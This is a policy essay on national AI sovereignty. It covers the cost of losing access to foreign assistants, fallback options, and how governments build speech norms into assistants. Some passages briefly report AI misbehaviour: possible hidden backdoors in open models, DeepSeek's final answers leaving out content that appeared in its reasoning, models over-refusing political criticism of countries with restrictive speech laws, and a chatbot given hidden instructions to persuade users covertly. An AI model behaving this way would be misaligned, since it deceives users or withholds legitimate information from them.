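The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe a country with an economy the size of South Korea's, where AI use is worth $50 million a day, or about 1 percent of output. In the first case, one company's newest model is unavailable for as long as Fable 5 was. In the others, all American assistants are unavailable for two months.

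| Invented example | One company's newest model | All American assistants, no domestic fallback | All American assistants, domestic fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Length | 19 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Daily value of the use affected | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Share the fallback cannot replace | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Yearly cost | $2.9 million | $48 million | $18 million |

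A domestic fallback changes the last term. It saves $30 million a year in a general cut-off, but does almost nothing if people lose only one American model, because they would rather switch to another.

By this estimate, a government would struggle to justify AI for All as insurance alone. The service will cost about $175 million in 2027. If it replaced another 50 percent of the value of use during a cut-off, as in the table, it would save the country $25 million for each day the cut-off lasted. It would pay for itself only if the country could expect an average of at least seven days of general cut-off a year. That could mean a 12 percent chance each year of a two-month cut-off, or a 2 percent chance of a year-long one. A government that expected a serious break with Washington might find this plausible, but most would need other reasons to pay for the service.

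A national model might also raise or lower the first two terms. A country that can manage without American AI gives Washington less to gain by threatening it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that such resilience increasingly deters threats. But it also warns that Washington could see a group of countries building an alternative to American technology as a challenge, and work to break the group up. Other sources of leverage, such as critical minerals, may work only once, because AI suppliers then look for other sources.

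The third term grows with usage. When a government spreads a foreign assistant through its schools, hospitals and companies, the country gains more while it has access and loses more in a cut-off, so it needs a better fallback as usage grows.

The formula leaves out some important factors. A cut-off is most likely during a war, a trade dispute or a wave of cyberattacks, when a day's use of AI may be worth far more than usual. Losses may also shrink as people find substitutes, or grow as unfinished work piles up. And an average understates how serious a rare disaster would be, since governments insure against disasters because they can't easily absorb the losses.

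### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | If one American company is cut off | If all American suppliers are cut off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several foreign suppliers | Works well | Works only if some are not American | One government can reach most of the best suppliers |
| A foreign open-weight model run at home | Works | Works, given enough chips and staff | Later models may not be open |
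| A national model | Works, but a foreign rival is usually better | Works, given enough chips and staff | Expensive, and usually behind the frontier |
| A cloud contract sold as sovereign | Depends on whose model it runs | Works, for a time, if the system is fully disconnected | The technology is still American |

**Using several suppliers** is the cheapest fallback, and the one that worked in June. An organisation needs only a standard interface, a set of test questions and a second contract. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expects companies and governments to look beyond American suppliers to Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere and the better Chinese open models. A second supplier under a different government protects against a wider range of government orders, even if its model is weaker.

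Nobody can take back downloaded weights, so the value of foreign open models as a fallback depends on how good they are. In June, DeepSeek's V4 was roughly level with the American models of February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months. It charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. A six-month lag would make little difference to most of what people ask a chatbot. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on closed ones, though still a form of dependence.

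The supply of free models may not last. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, points out that companies spend billions on training and struggle to recover that money from models they give away. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly for safety reasons, and Alibaba also kept two recent Qwen models closed. The essay also warns that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, which researchers still can't reliably detect. That risk matters more for a defence ministry than for a chatbot that explains tax forms.

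If companies stopped publishing weights, countries could keep the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind each month. A government can at least store and test each good open model as it comes out, for very little money.

**A national model.** *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a better case for national models than most governments do, because its proposal doesn't depend on reaching the frontier. The country would still use American systems first, and a state-backed laboratory would maintain an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited. Domestic companies could build specialised products on the same model. A tolerable alternative would also help the country bargain with American suppliers over price and access, even if it never needed the model in an emergency.

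The essay's historical example is the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised against the project because the country had no iron ore and little capital, but by 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The example shows that a country can acquire an advantage it didn't start with. But POSCO could win customers by making ordinary steel more cheaply, and it didn't have to compete with free steel of good quality. A national model has to compete with free open-weight models, and its customers notice within months when it falls behind.

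A national model is worth its extra cost as a fallback mainly if developers stop releasing open weights or the weights prove unsafe. Building one also keeps people in the country who can train a model and update an old one. The French AI and Digital Council makes a different argument. It warns Europe against giving up model development to focus on applications, citing the loss of access to Mythos. But a model below the frontier wouldn't have replaced Mythos, which was valuable because it was better at cybersecurity than any other model.

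South Korea's frontier programme, which costs about $3.3 billion, is an attempt to solve that problem. In the invented example, a general cut-off would cost Koreans $40 million a day. Even if the programme prevented that entire loss, it would have to cover about 80 days of cut-off to pay for itself as insurance, so the government will have to justify most of the expense by the industrial benefits it hopes for. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, doubts that a gap of a few percentage points in capability justifies an all-out race, and would rather Europe built smaller, more efficient models.

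American companies also sell "sovereign clouds", cloud services meant to protect customers from US government orders. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford HAI, sorts these services into three types.

1. The American company runs the cloud, but stores data locally and lets customers hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that American law still reaches them.
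2. A local company runs the cloud using American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. This arrangement helps to protect data from American courts.
3. The system sits in the customer's own building or another secure site, cut off from the supplier's network. It is the only one of the three designed to keep working after a cut-off, and most buyers are armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

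The first two types protect data much better than they protect access. In June, buying Fable 5 through a cloud company made no difference to access, and the French council concludes that hosting an American service on French soil would not prevent a shutdown. A cloud of either type could still run an open-weight model, so its value as a fallback depends on what the customer has installed there. Even a disconnected system needs new software, spare parts and eventually new chips.

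Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Nvidia, for example, promises countries full ownership of their AI, but moving to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the finding goes against its donors' interests. Local suppliers don't solve the problem, because nearly all of them use Nvidia's chips or foreign models. Their customers are better placed in one respect than those of a closed American model, because chips already in the country keep working after an export ban, while an order like June's takes effect the same night.

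### Running a model for millions of people

Running a model as a service takes more than weights and chips. Engineers have to group users' requests so that the chips process them efficiently, reuse earlier calculations, move work between machines, and fix faults at night. They call this work serving the model, or inference. *The Sovereign Inference Gap* argues that governments pay for models and chips because they can announce a model and count chips, and assume that someone will take care of serving.

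The essay's main example is India. Its national mission has committed about $1.25 billion and offers researchers and companies more than 38,000 chips at under a dollar an hour, but the country has no domestic platform that serves models on a large scale. Each laboratory either uses scarce researchers to build its own system or relies on a foreign platform to reach customers. In the second case, a foreign company could switch off an Indian model paid for with Indian public money. The essay's budget figures are approximate, and its claim that many publicly owned chips sit idle comes from experience in the industry. But Sarvam's waiting list for Indus fits the general point that India lacks a large domestic platform for serving models.

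In an emergency, a fallback would also have to grow many times over within days. The chips South Korea plans to use for AI for All in 2027 could handle plain conversation for everyone who now uses the ChatGPT app there. But if each message took five times as many tokens, as it might with agents and reasoning models, each chip would have to produce about 1,950 tokens a second, just under a quarter of Nvidia's best reported speed. That would leave little capacity for companies that had lost their own American suppliers. In a cut-off, South Korea might therefore have a chatbot for everyone but not enough capacity for office agents and programmers.

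Doubling the pool and keeping half of it idle would cost another 170 billion won a year. It would be cheaper for the state to reserve the right to take over chips that normally train models or serve researchers, and to have the software ready to switch them over. A government would also need to decide in advance who gets access first, so that hospitals and emergency services don't have to wait behind less urgent users.

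### Whether a fallback that nobody uses would work

A fallback that nobody used day to day would probably fail in the first weeks of a crisis. Engineers wouldn't know how it behaved with millions of users, companies wouldn't have connected it to their systems, and most people wouldn't have heard of it. The move to Opus 4.8 in June went easily because people already had it.

The whole population doesn't have to use the fallback every day, and that could cost more than the cut-offs it guards against. In the invented example, sending one request in twenty to a model that delivers 30 percent less value would cost about $270 million a year, against a saving of $30 million. The fallback should get regular work that it does as well as the foreign model, such as translating routine letters, summarising documents or answering questions from a government website. That would keep the software tested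 and the staff in practice, with little loss to users. If people use AI for All, its requirement that Korean models handle at least half of the use would provide this practice on a much larger scale.

The organisations that matter most in a crisis should also rehearse a cutoff. A hospital, bank or ministry could stop using its foreign AI supplier for one day each year and work with the fallback. Staff would soon find out which tasks the fallback couldn't do, and could decide whether to improve it, keep a second foreign supplier for those tasks, or do them without AI until access returned.

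## How national speech norms are built into an assistant

A government that trusts its foreign suppliers to keep their services running may still want a say in what assistants tell its citizens. It doesn't always need its own model for that. An assistant's answer about a disputed border depends on the text the model was trained on, the answers its makers rewarded, and any instructions, filters and web pages that the application adds later. Whoever runs the application controls those additions, even if another company owns the model.

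### Three meanings of national values

Politicians who want an assistant to reflect national values may mean that it should know the country's language and have local knowledge, follow the country's legal limits on speech, or give its government's preferred account of contested matters. Democracies and authoritarian states pursue all three.

| Meaning | Example from a democracy | Example from an authoritarian state |
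|---|---|---|
| Language and local knowledge | India's Sarvam trains models for Indian languages | Abu Dhabi's Jais models aim at Arabic dialects and customs |
| Legal limits on speech | Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust | Vietnam imprisons people for posts that criticise the government |
| Preferred account of a contested matter | South Korea holds that the Dokdo islets are indisputably Korean | China holds that Taiwan is part of China |

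Hardly anyone objects to an assistant that writes good Hindi. A legal limit on what an assistant says can be no fairer than the law behind it. Requiring an assistant to give a country's preferred account of an issue is the most contentious, because it can mean leaving out something true. For example, South Korea controls Dokdo, which Japan also claims. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership as disputed, and that this answer spurred Korean efforts to build their own models. GPT-4 was right that Japan disputes the ownership, but the Korean objection was that a neutral description makes Japan's claim look respectable.

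In practice, cultural adaptation and censorship can be hard to tell apart. Thailand's science agency presents its Pathumma model as trained to understand Thai context and culture, but Thai law punishes criticism of the monarchy, so a model's silence about the king could pass for cultural sensitivity. In June 2025, Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by Freedom House researchers, warns that some governments will use the promotion of local culture to justify censorship.

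### Where a norm can enter

| Entry point | Who can set it | How precisely it works | What a user can see | Needs control of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The organisation that trains the model | Poorly: it shifts many answers a little | Nothing, unless the maker publishes the data | Yes |
| Later training on preferred answers | Anyone who holds the weights, or a customer whose supplier sells this service | Fairly well by topic, with side effects on nearby topics | Nothing | Yes, or the supplier's help |
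| Written behaviour rules | The model's maker | Clear on paper, uneven in practice | Everything, if the maker publishes them | Yes, because the maker trains the model to follow them |
| Hidden instructions | Whoever runs the application | Well for a few topics, but they can misfire | Usually nothing | No |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the application | Exactly for words, badly for meaning | The block, but rarely the reason | No |
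| Sources the assistant searches | Whoever runs the application | Very well for facts on those pages | The links, but not what is missing | No |

During the first stage of training, a model learns to continue enormous amounts of text and picks up the descriptions that occur most often. A country whose language makes up a tiny part of the web therefore has little influence on what the model learns, unless it trains a model itself or persuades a developer to use more of its books and newspapers.

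Later training is more deliberate. People or another model compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, made a mistake at this stage when they adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Chinese partly with datasets from the mainland. The resulting model gave the national day as 1 October, the People's Republic's, and named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. The academy withdrew it within days. Anyone with a model's weights can also repeat this stage to undo somebody else's norms. In February 2025, Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 topics that Beijing censors.

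Some companies write down how they want their models to behave and then train the models accordingly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public example. OpenAI concedes in it that its models don't yet fully follow it, so readers can learn what the company intends but can't be sure how the models will answer.

The operator of an assistant can put hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. These take little work to write and take effect immediately. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts.

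Filters are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. Security researchers wrote 80 sensitive queries with three experts on Chinese information controls, and found that Chinese services block them when the user asks, when the assistant searches and when it replies. Blocking at the first stage was extremely consistent in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao. Filters can also be crude. For example, Baidu's ERNIE asked users to talk about something else and sometimes restarted the chat window, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

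An operator can influence an assistant's facts most easily by choosing what it searches. Lu and colleagues describe governments that buy a foreign model but have it answer only from their own files. In Lisbon, access to government pages improved answers more than training on Portuguese did. A government without an assistant can also influence answers by publishing clear official pages in the local language, which any assistant that searches the web can find. The assistant will also find pages by the government's critics, unless its operator excludes them.

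### Laws that bind every supplier

A government can regulate all these entry points in assistants it doesn't own. China's content rules for generative AI apply to every company that serves the mainland public, wherever it is based. The main duties, according to *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025), are that outputs must reflect "Socialist Core Values" and must not challenge state authority or encourage its subversion.

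In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, since made a national standard, that turns these phrases into tests. Companies must sample their training text and drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. They must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. They also need 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so to comply, a company must have its assistant give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject.

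Vietnam's rules also require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics, according to Just Security. Vietnam is the more informative case for other countries because ChatGPT is available there, so its supplier has to decide whether to comply, leave, or wait to see whether anyone enforces the rule. Vietnam has made large platforms comply before. By the government's own count, Facebook and YouTube remove the great majority of posts that it asks them to.

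Democracies can use the same method for narrower limits. A German court can hold a company responsible for an assistant that denies the Holocaust, even if Germany owns none of the chips it runs on. Such laws have wider coverage than a national assistant because they apply to the products people already use. But a supplier can withdraw from a small market at little cost, and its users there would lose more than the supplier. Legislators are also better at defining what an assistant must not say than at requiring it to show good judgment about local customs.

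### Localisation agreed with the supplier

The alternative is to negotiate. OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 and planned ten projects with countries or regions as the programme's first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that one of the big questions at the time was how far the company would customise ChatGPT for governments.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything added. The first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

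These terms rest on the Model Spec, which ranks instructions at five levels. From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which bind everyone; system rules, which OpenAI sets for particular products or kinds of user; developers' instructions; users' instructions; and guidelines, which a model may set aside when the context suggests it. Localisation can override only guidelines, except to comply with the law. The rule that ChatGPT should take an objective point of view is at the user level, so a Korean user can ask for a one-sided essay on Dokdo, but the Korean government can't have ChatGPT give everyone a one-sided account.

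OpenAI's strictest promises cover only the products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages but doesn't require developers and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. A ministry that built its own assistant on OpenAI's models would be a developer, so its instructions would outrank the user-level rule on objectivity.

| What a government might ask for | In ChatGPT for consumers | In the government's own assistant on OpenAI's models |
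|---|---|---|
| Local language, accent and curriculum | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leave out material that is illegal in the country | Allowed, with a notice in each affected answer | Allowed, and the notice is optional |
| Give only the government's side of a territorial dispute | Forbidden, unless a law requires it | Possible, unless it amounts to manipulation |
| Help to persecute critics or run mass surveillance | Forbidden | Forbidden |

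The exception for legal compliance leaves room for censorship. The terms don't restrict it to democratic laws, so a legislature could pass a law requiring limits on speech that its ministers had failed to negotiate. Users would at least see a notice. If the country also outlawed the notice, OpenAI would have to break its promise, break the law or leave, and it has not announced which it would choose. OpenAI could invoke its ban on uses that manipulate people at scale or erode civic participation against such a law, but the government it would be judging is also its customer.

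Both parties can rely on the main terms for now. In March 2026 OpenAI restated its commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. The company rewrote much of its Model Spec on 29 October, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the basic prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same. Models should now follow relevant social norms by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could give them more room for local manners, but it doesn't loosen the rule on facts.

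### How differently Chinese and Western assistants answer

China's rules have a clear effect on political answers. Zhang put the same questions to three Chinese assistants (DeepSeek, Doubao and ERNIE) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude). All three Chinese assistants refused to describe the Tiananmen Square protests or changed the subject, while both American ones gave summaries with a range of death tolls. Asked about differing views of June 1989, DeepSeek praised the Communist Party's development goals. The answers differed much less on questions that suited the Party. Both groups credited it with raising living standards, though Claude also mentioned inequality, pollution and curtailed liberties. Zhang found that the American assistants sometimes took a negative tone towards China. The study used a small set of questions and judged tone by hand, so it is better evidence of how the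 answers differ than of how much.

In a larger comparison, researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions, repeating the experiment more than 100 times because chatbots' answers vary. Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were inaccurate, with DeepSeek the worst, while no American model exceeded 10 percent. The two best Chinese models did about as well as some American ones on this measure, which doesn't count refusals.

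These norms apply to foreign users too. When Reporters Without Borders set its test accounts to New York and asked questions in simplified Chinese, DeepSeek, ERNIE and Qwen still kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives (*Controlling information in the age of AI*). The Stanford and Princeton team found the same pattern in English.

American models also apply other countries' speech restrictions outside those countries. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ran tests in Australia on ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. It asked them to write political criticism of five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five freer ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the models refused an average of 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent about the freer ones. No Thai or Saudi law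 applied to the tester, so the models had apparently learned the restrictions in training. Refusal rates varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

An assistant that refuses fewer questions is not necessarily more helpful. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab that studies access to information, asked DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini for advice on labour organising in China, where independent unions are illegal. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* concludes that a Chinese worker may get better practical advice from DeepSeek, despite its censorship. DeepSeek had much more detailed material on the subject, but its moderation system suppressed it, so the testers had to keep rephrasing their questions to get it. ChatGPT and Gemini were freer to answer but often less informed, according to Gazzetta's *The AI knowledge divide*.

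In this case the model learned local knowledge from Chinese training text, but China's speech rules kept that knowledge from users. A country could in principle train a model on local text without imposing such rules. Someone who runs DeepSeek's open weights on their own machine already avoids the application's filters, though not the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. The experiment covered one subject in one country, so it can't show that domestic models are generally better informed. They probably do have an advantage on labour disputes, because much of the useful material is local and in Chinese.

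### Whether national models match their own people

Controlling a model's political answers doesn't give it the country's other values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires, one on moral judgements and one on ethical norms from the World Values Survey. It compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the first, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants on the second. To allow for people who give high ratings to everything, it compared which values each person or model rated above its own average. The Chinese models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the difference only slightly.

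A Chinese model can repeat the Communist Party's position on Taiwan and still give American answers about divorce or loyalty. China's tests concentrate on political and legal matters, and developers use targeted training and filters to pass them. The rest of a model's outlook comes from its training text, much of which is in English, and perhaps also from the answers of American models, which some Chinese developers have used as training data.

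National models in other countries have a mixed record even on language and local knowledge. Lu and colleagues report that Malaysia's ILMU outperforms global models on tests in Malay. But *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found cases where homegrown models were significantly less accurate than foreign ones on their own country's language and culture, and often missed basic safety standards.

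Some regional models are also built on foreign ones. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compares several models, including a Singaporean version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen, and warns that a developer's location is not evidence that its model represents the people who live there. Singapore backed SEA-LION partly to avoid an American slant, but using Qwen means it now has to check for a Chinese slant.

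Foreign models don't match the opinions of most populations either. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models adequately matched opinion in only a few countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with the preferences of about 15,000 people in five countries. The models clustered around secular values and individual self-expression in every language except Hindi, where some moved towards tradition and security. People's preferences varied far more than the models' did, both within each country and between countries.

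An operator can try to fix the mismatch by changing the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested this on three models. Stating the user's country in an English prompt moved the answers towards collective values, such as duty to family, by between 0.55 and 1.21 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Writing in the user's own language had a weaker and less predictable effect, making Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist. Naming the country in a hidden instruction can therefore shift a model's answers strongly, but a model that moves towards what it associates with Kenya or Japan could overshoot or produce a stereotype.

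Language alone is an especially unreliable way to give an assistant a country's political norms. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models in 16 languages and found that the position they treat as politically neutral shifted with the language of the question. The direction of the shift varied by topic, so two languages that differed on one topic could agree or swap places on another. The shifts also had no detectable relation to the values that speakers of those languages express in surveys, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out. A government can't assume that an assistant that speaks its language will be neutral by its citizens' standards.

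### The case for owning the model

A government can get an assistant to obey the law and know local facts by regulating suppliers, writing instructions and providing good web pages. The better argument for controlling the weights concerns framing, the influence over what seems reasonable that worries Lu and colleagues. Hidden instructions and filters work on topics that somebody has anticipated, such as the disputed Dokdo islets, but a ministry can't write a rule for every conversation about whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, how openly to disagree with a boss, or how much to tell a dying patient. The answers to those questions come from training, and people ask them far more often than they ask about Dokdo.

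Suppliers can also change such answers without consulting anyone abroad. In October, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI cut back the parts of its Model Spec that had told models to love humanity and be curious, and treated these traits as matters of style. The change applied to users in every country at once. A government that holds its assistant's weights can at least decide when the assistant changes.

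How much this influence matters is less certain than supporters of national assistants suggest. A person who asks an assistant about a care home also talks to relatives and doctors. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report on Chinese models by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, research into how chatbots affect people's opinions and votes has only just begun. A government could reasonably pay for some protection against an influence of unknown size, but would struggle to justify a frontier model on this ground alone.

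A government can control a model's weights without building the model from scratch, by retraining a foreign open-weight model on its own data and preferred answers. Lu and colleagues say this gives it full control over the adapted weights at much lower cost. Perplexity's version of R1 suggests that retraining can change a model's answers on a list of topics. Retraining seems unlikely to change a model's whole outlook, given how much of the American outlook survived in models that Chinese companies trained themselves.

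The harder problem is deciding whose values to train into the assistant. A model built in a country will reflect its developers, its training text and the officials who fund it, and the country's citizens may disagree with all three. China and Vietnam let their ruling Communist parties decide. A democracy needs a procedure that its citizens would accept. *LKValues* (2026) describes one for Sri Lanka, which has no official list of national values. The researchers surveyed people in Sinhala, Tamil and English, kept 40 values that a majority endorsed, and built datasets from them to train and test models.

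Asking the public is a better start than asking a ministry, but a majority rule is a flawed way to choose values in Sri Lanka, which fought a civil war along ethnic lines until 2009. The list would leave out a value that most Tamils hold and most Sinhalese reject. The researchers could add a second list of matters on which Sri Lankans disagree and train the model to describe each side fairly. Koreans objected when GPT-4 gave Dokdo similarly neutral treatment, but in Sri Lanka the competing views would all belong to the country's own citizens.

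## What speech norms achieve when users can switch

A government can build its norms into a national assistant fairly precisely, but those norms affect only the conversations people have with that assistant. In an open market, someone who dislikes its answer about a disputed border can ask ChatGPT instead.

### How far a norm reaches

A norm's reach is how much it changes the answers a whole population gets from AI assistants. It depends on three quantities for each topic:

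- w is the topic's share of all conversations with assistants.
- s is the national assistant's share of the conversations on that topic.
- d is how far its answers on the topic differ from foreign assistants' answers, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common).

reach = sum over all topics of w × s × d

A reach of 0.01 has the same effect on the total as replacing one answer in every hundred with a completely different one.

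Let S be the average of s and D the average of d, with each topic counting in proportion to w. Each topic's s is then S plus a deviation, and each d is D plus a deviation. Multiplying these out gives four terms per topic, and two of them vanish in the sum because deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves

reach = S × D + sum over all topics of w × (s − S) × (d − D)

The last sum is the covariance of s and d. It is positive if people favour the national assistant on the topics where its answers differ most, and negative if they go elsewhere for those topics.

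Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Everyday topics | Sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations (w) | 97% | 3% |
| National assistant's share (s) | 20.5% | 5% |
| Difference in answers (d) | 0 | 0.5 |
| w × s × d | 0 | 0.00075 |

The average share S is about 20 percent and the average difference D is 0.015, so S × D is 0.003. Adding the covariance of about −0.00225 leaves a reach of 0.00075. If the assistant had 20 percent of conversations on every topic, its reach would be 0.003. Its uneven share across topics therefore removes three-quarters of the norm's effect without changing its overall market share.

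### How often people raise the topics

The 3 percent in the example is realistic for all political topics together. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent. The definition was broad enough to include help with a benefits form, and most of the requests were practical. People had agreed to share these conversations or had posted them publicly, so the sample may not be typical of private use.

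A single topic takes up a far smaller share of conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for an experiment with 3,160 American voters, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Immigration accounted for 0.3 percent of conversations on it and abortion for 0.04 percent. If a government cared only about a topic with a 0.3 percent share, the reach in the example would fall to 0.000075.

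The share can rise when politics is in the news. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that Americans ask Claude for political information, not recommendations, and do so more near elections.

A norm that slightly changes a large part of everyday advice could reach further than one about a border. If it covered 30 percent of conversations, changed the answers by 0.05, and left the assistant's share at 20 percent, its reach would be 0.003, four times that of the sensitive norm. The model's general outlook on family or work would have this sort of influence, and would give users little reason to leave.

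### Whether users notice

Refusals are the easiest norm to notice. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses, which included correct and false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent.

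These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, and the questions avoided politics, so people might react differently to a legal restriction. OpenAI promises to show a notice when local law makes ChatGPT leave something out. Still, the result suggests that such notices may work for a few narrow laws but annoy people if they appear often. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how users react to chatbots' safety limits, people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers.

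A developer that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to make its assistant answer part of a question and leave out the rest. DeepSeek often answers this way. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals on sensitive subjects, but the model's step-by-step reasoning often contained material about civic rights or public protest that its final answer left out. Someone who sees only the final answer may not know that anything is missing.

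Subtle persuasion is harder to hide than omission, but users react to it only mildly. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their views on one policy. Their ratings of how much it was "trying to persuade" them were about 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and they were about 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week.

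Critics can alert users to a slant they hadn't noticed. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Reading this cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent and made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Any opposition party could make the same accusation against a state-funded assistant, whether or not it was true.

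### Which questions people take elsewhere

Evidence from China suggests that the covariance can be negative. Chinese users have good, free domestic assistants and need a VPN or a reseller to reach ChatGPT, yet some still choose between the two by topic.

Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese assistants, often because they trusted those assistants with their data. One office worker said she could seek legal protection as a citizen if something went wrong with a domestic service, but wouldn't know whom to call if her data leaked abroad. A graduate student used DeepSeek for the same reason, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer said that domestic assistants gave preset answers about the government's shortcomings,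 while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms.

The student and the lawyer gave different reasons for switching to a foreign assistant. The lawyer wanted a franker answer, which a national assistant could give if its rules allowed it. The student was afraid of who might read her conversation, so a franker answer wouldn't bring her back to the national one. A government that wants people to raise sensitive matters with its assistant would also have to convince them that officials can't see what they write.

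A sample of twenty people can show that this behaviour exists but not how common it is. A larger survey suggests that it depends on trust in the state. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used both domestic and foreign assistants. Respondents rated their trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT out of five, with separate ratings for belief in the assistant's competence and for emotional trust, such as willingness to confide in it.

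| Trust in government and its AI policy | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek's advantage nearly disappeared among people with low trust in the government. Huang and colleagues suggest that people with high trust see an assistant's restrictions as protection. They didn't test this directly, and many respondents were students. If they are right, a domestic assistant's political norms mostly reach people who already agree with the government, and the people the government most wants to persuade are the most likely to use a different assistant.

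Conditions in Russia are similar, but there is no comparable evidence. According to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT tend to refuse questions about Russian-born figures. Many Russians also use ChatGPT, but nobody has measured which questions they ask it instead.

### Whether people leave over values

Users can also abandon an assistant because they object to its maker. The best-known case began in February 2026, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal, with similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Campaigners told people to cancel ChatGPT.

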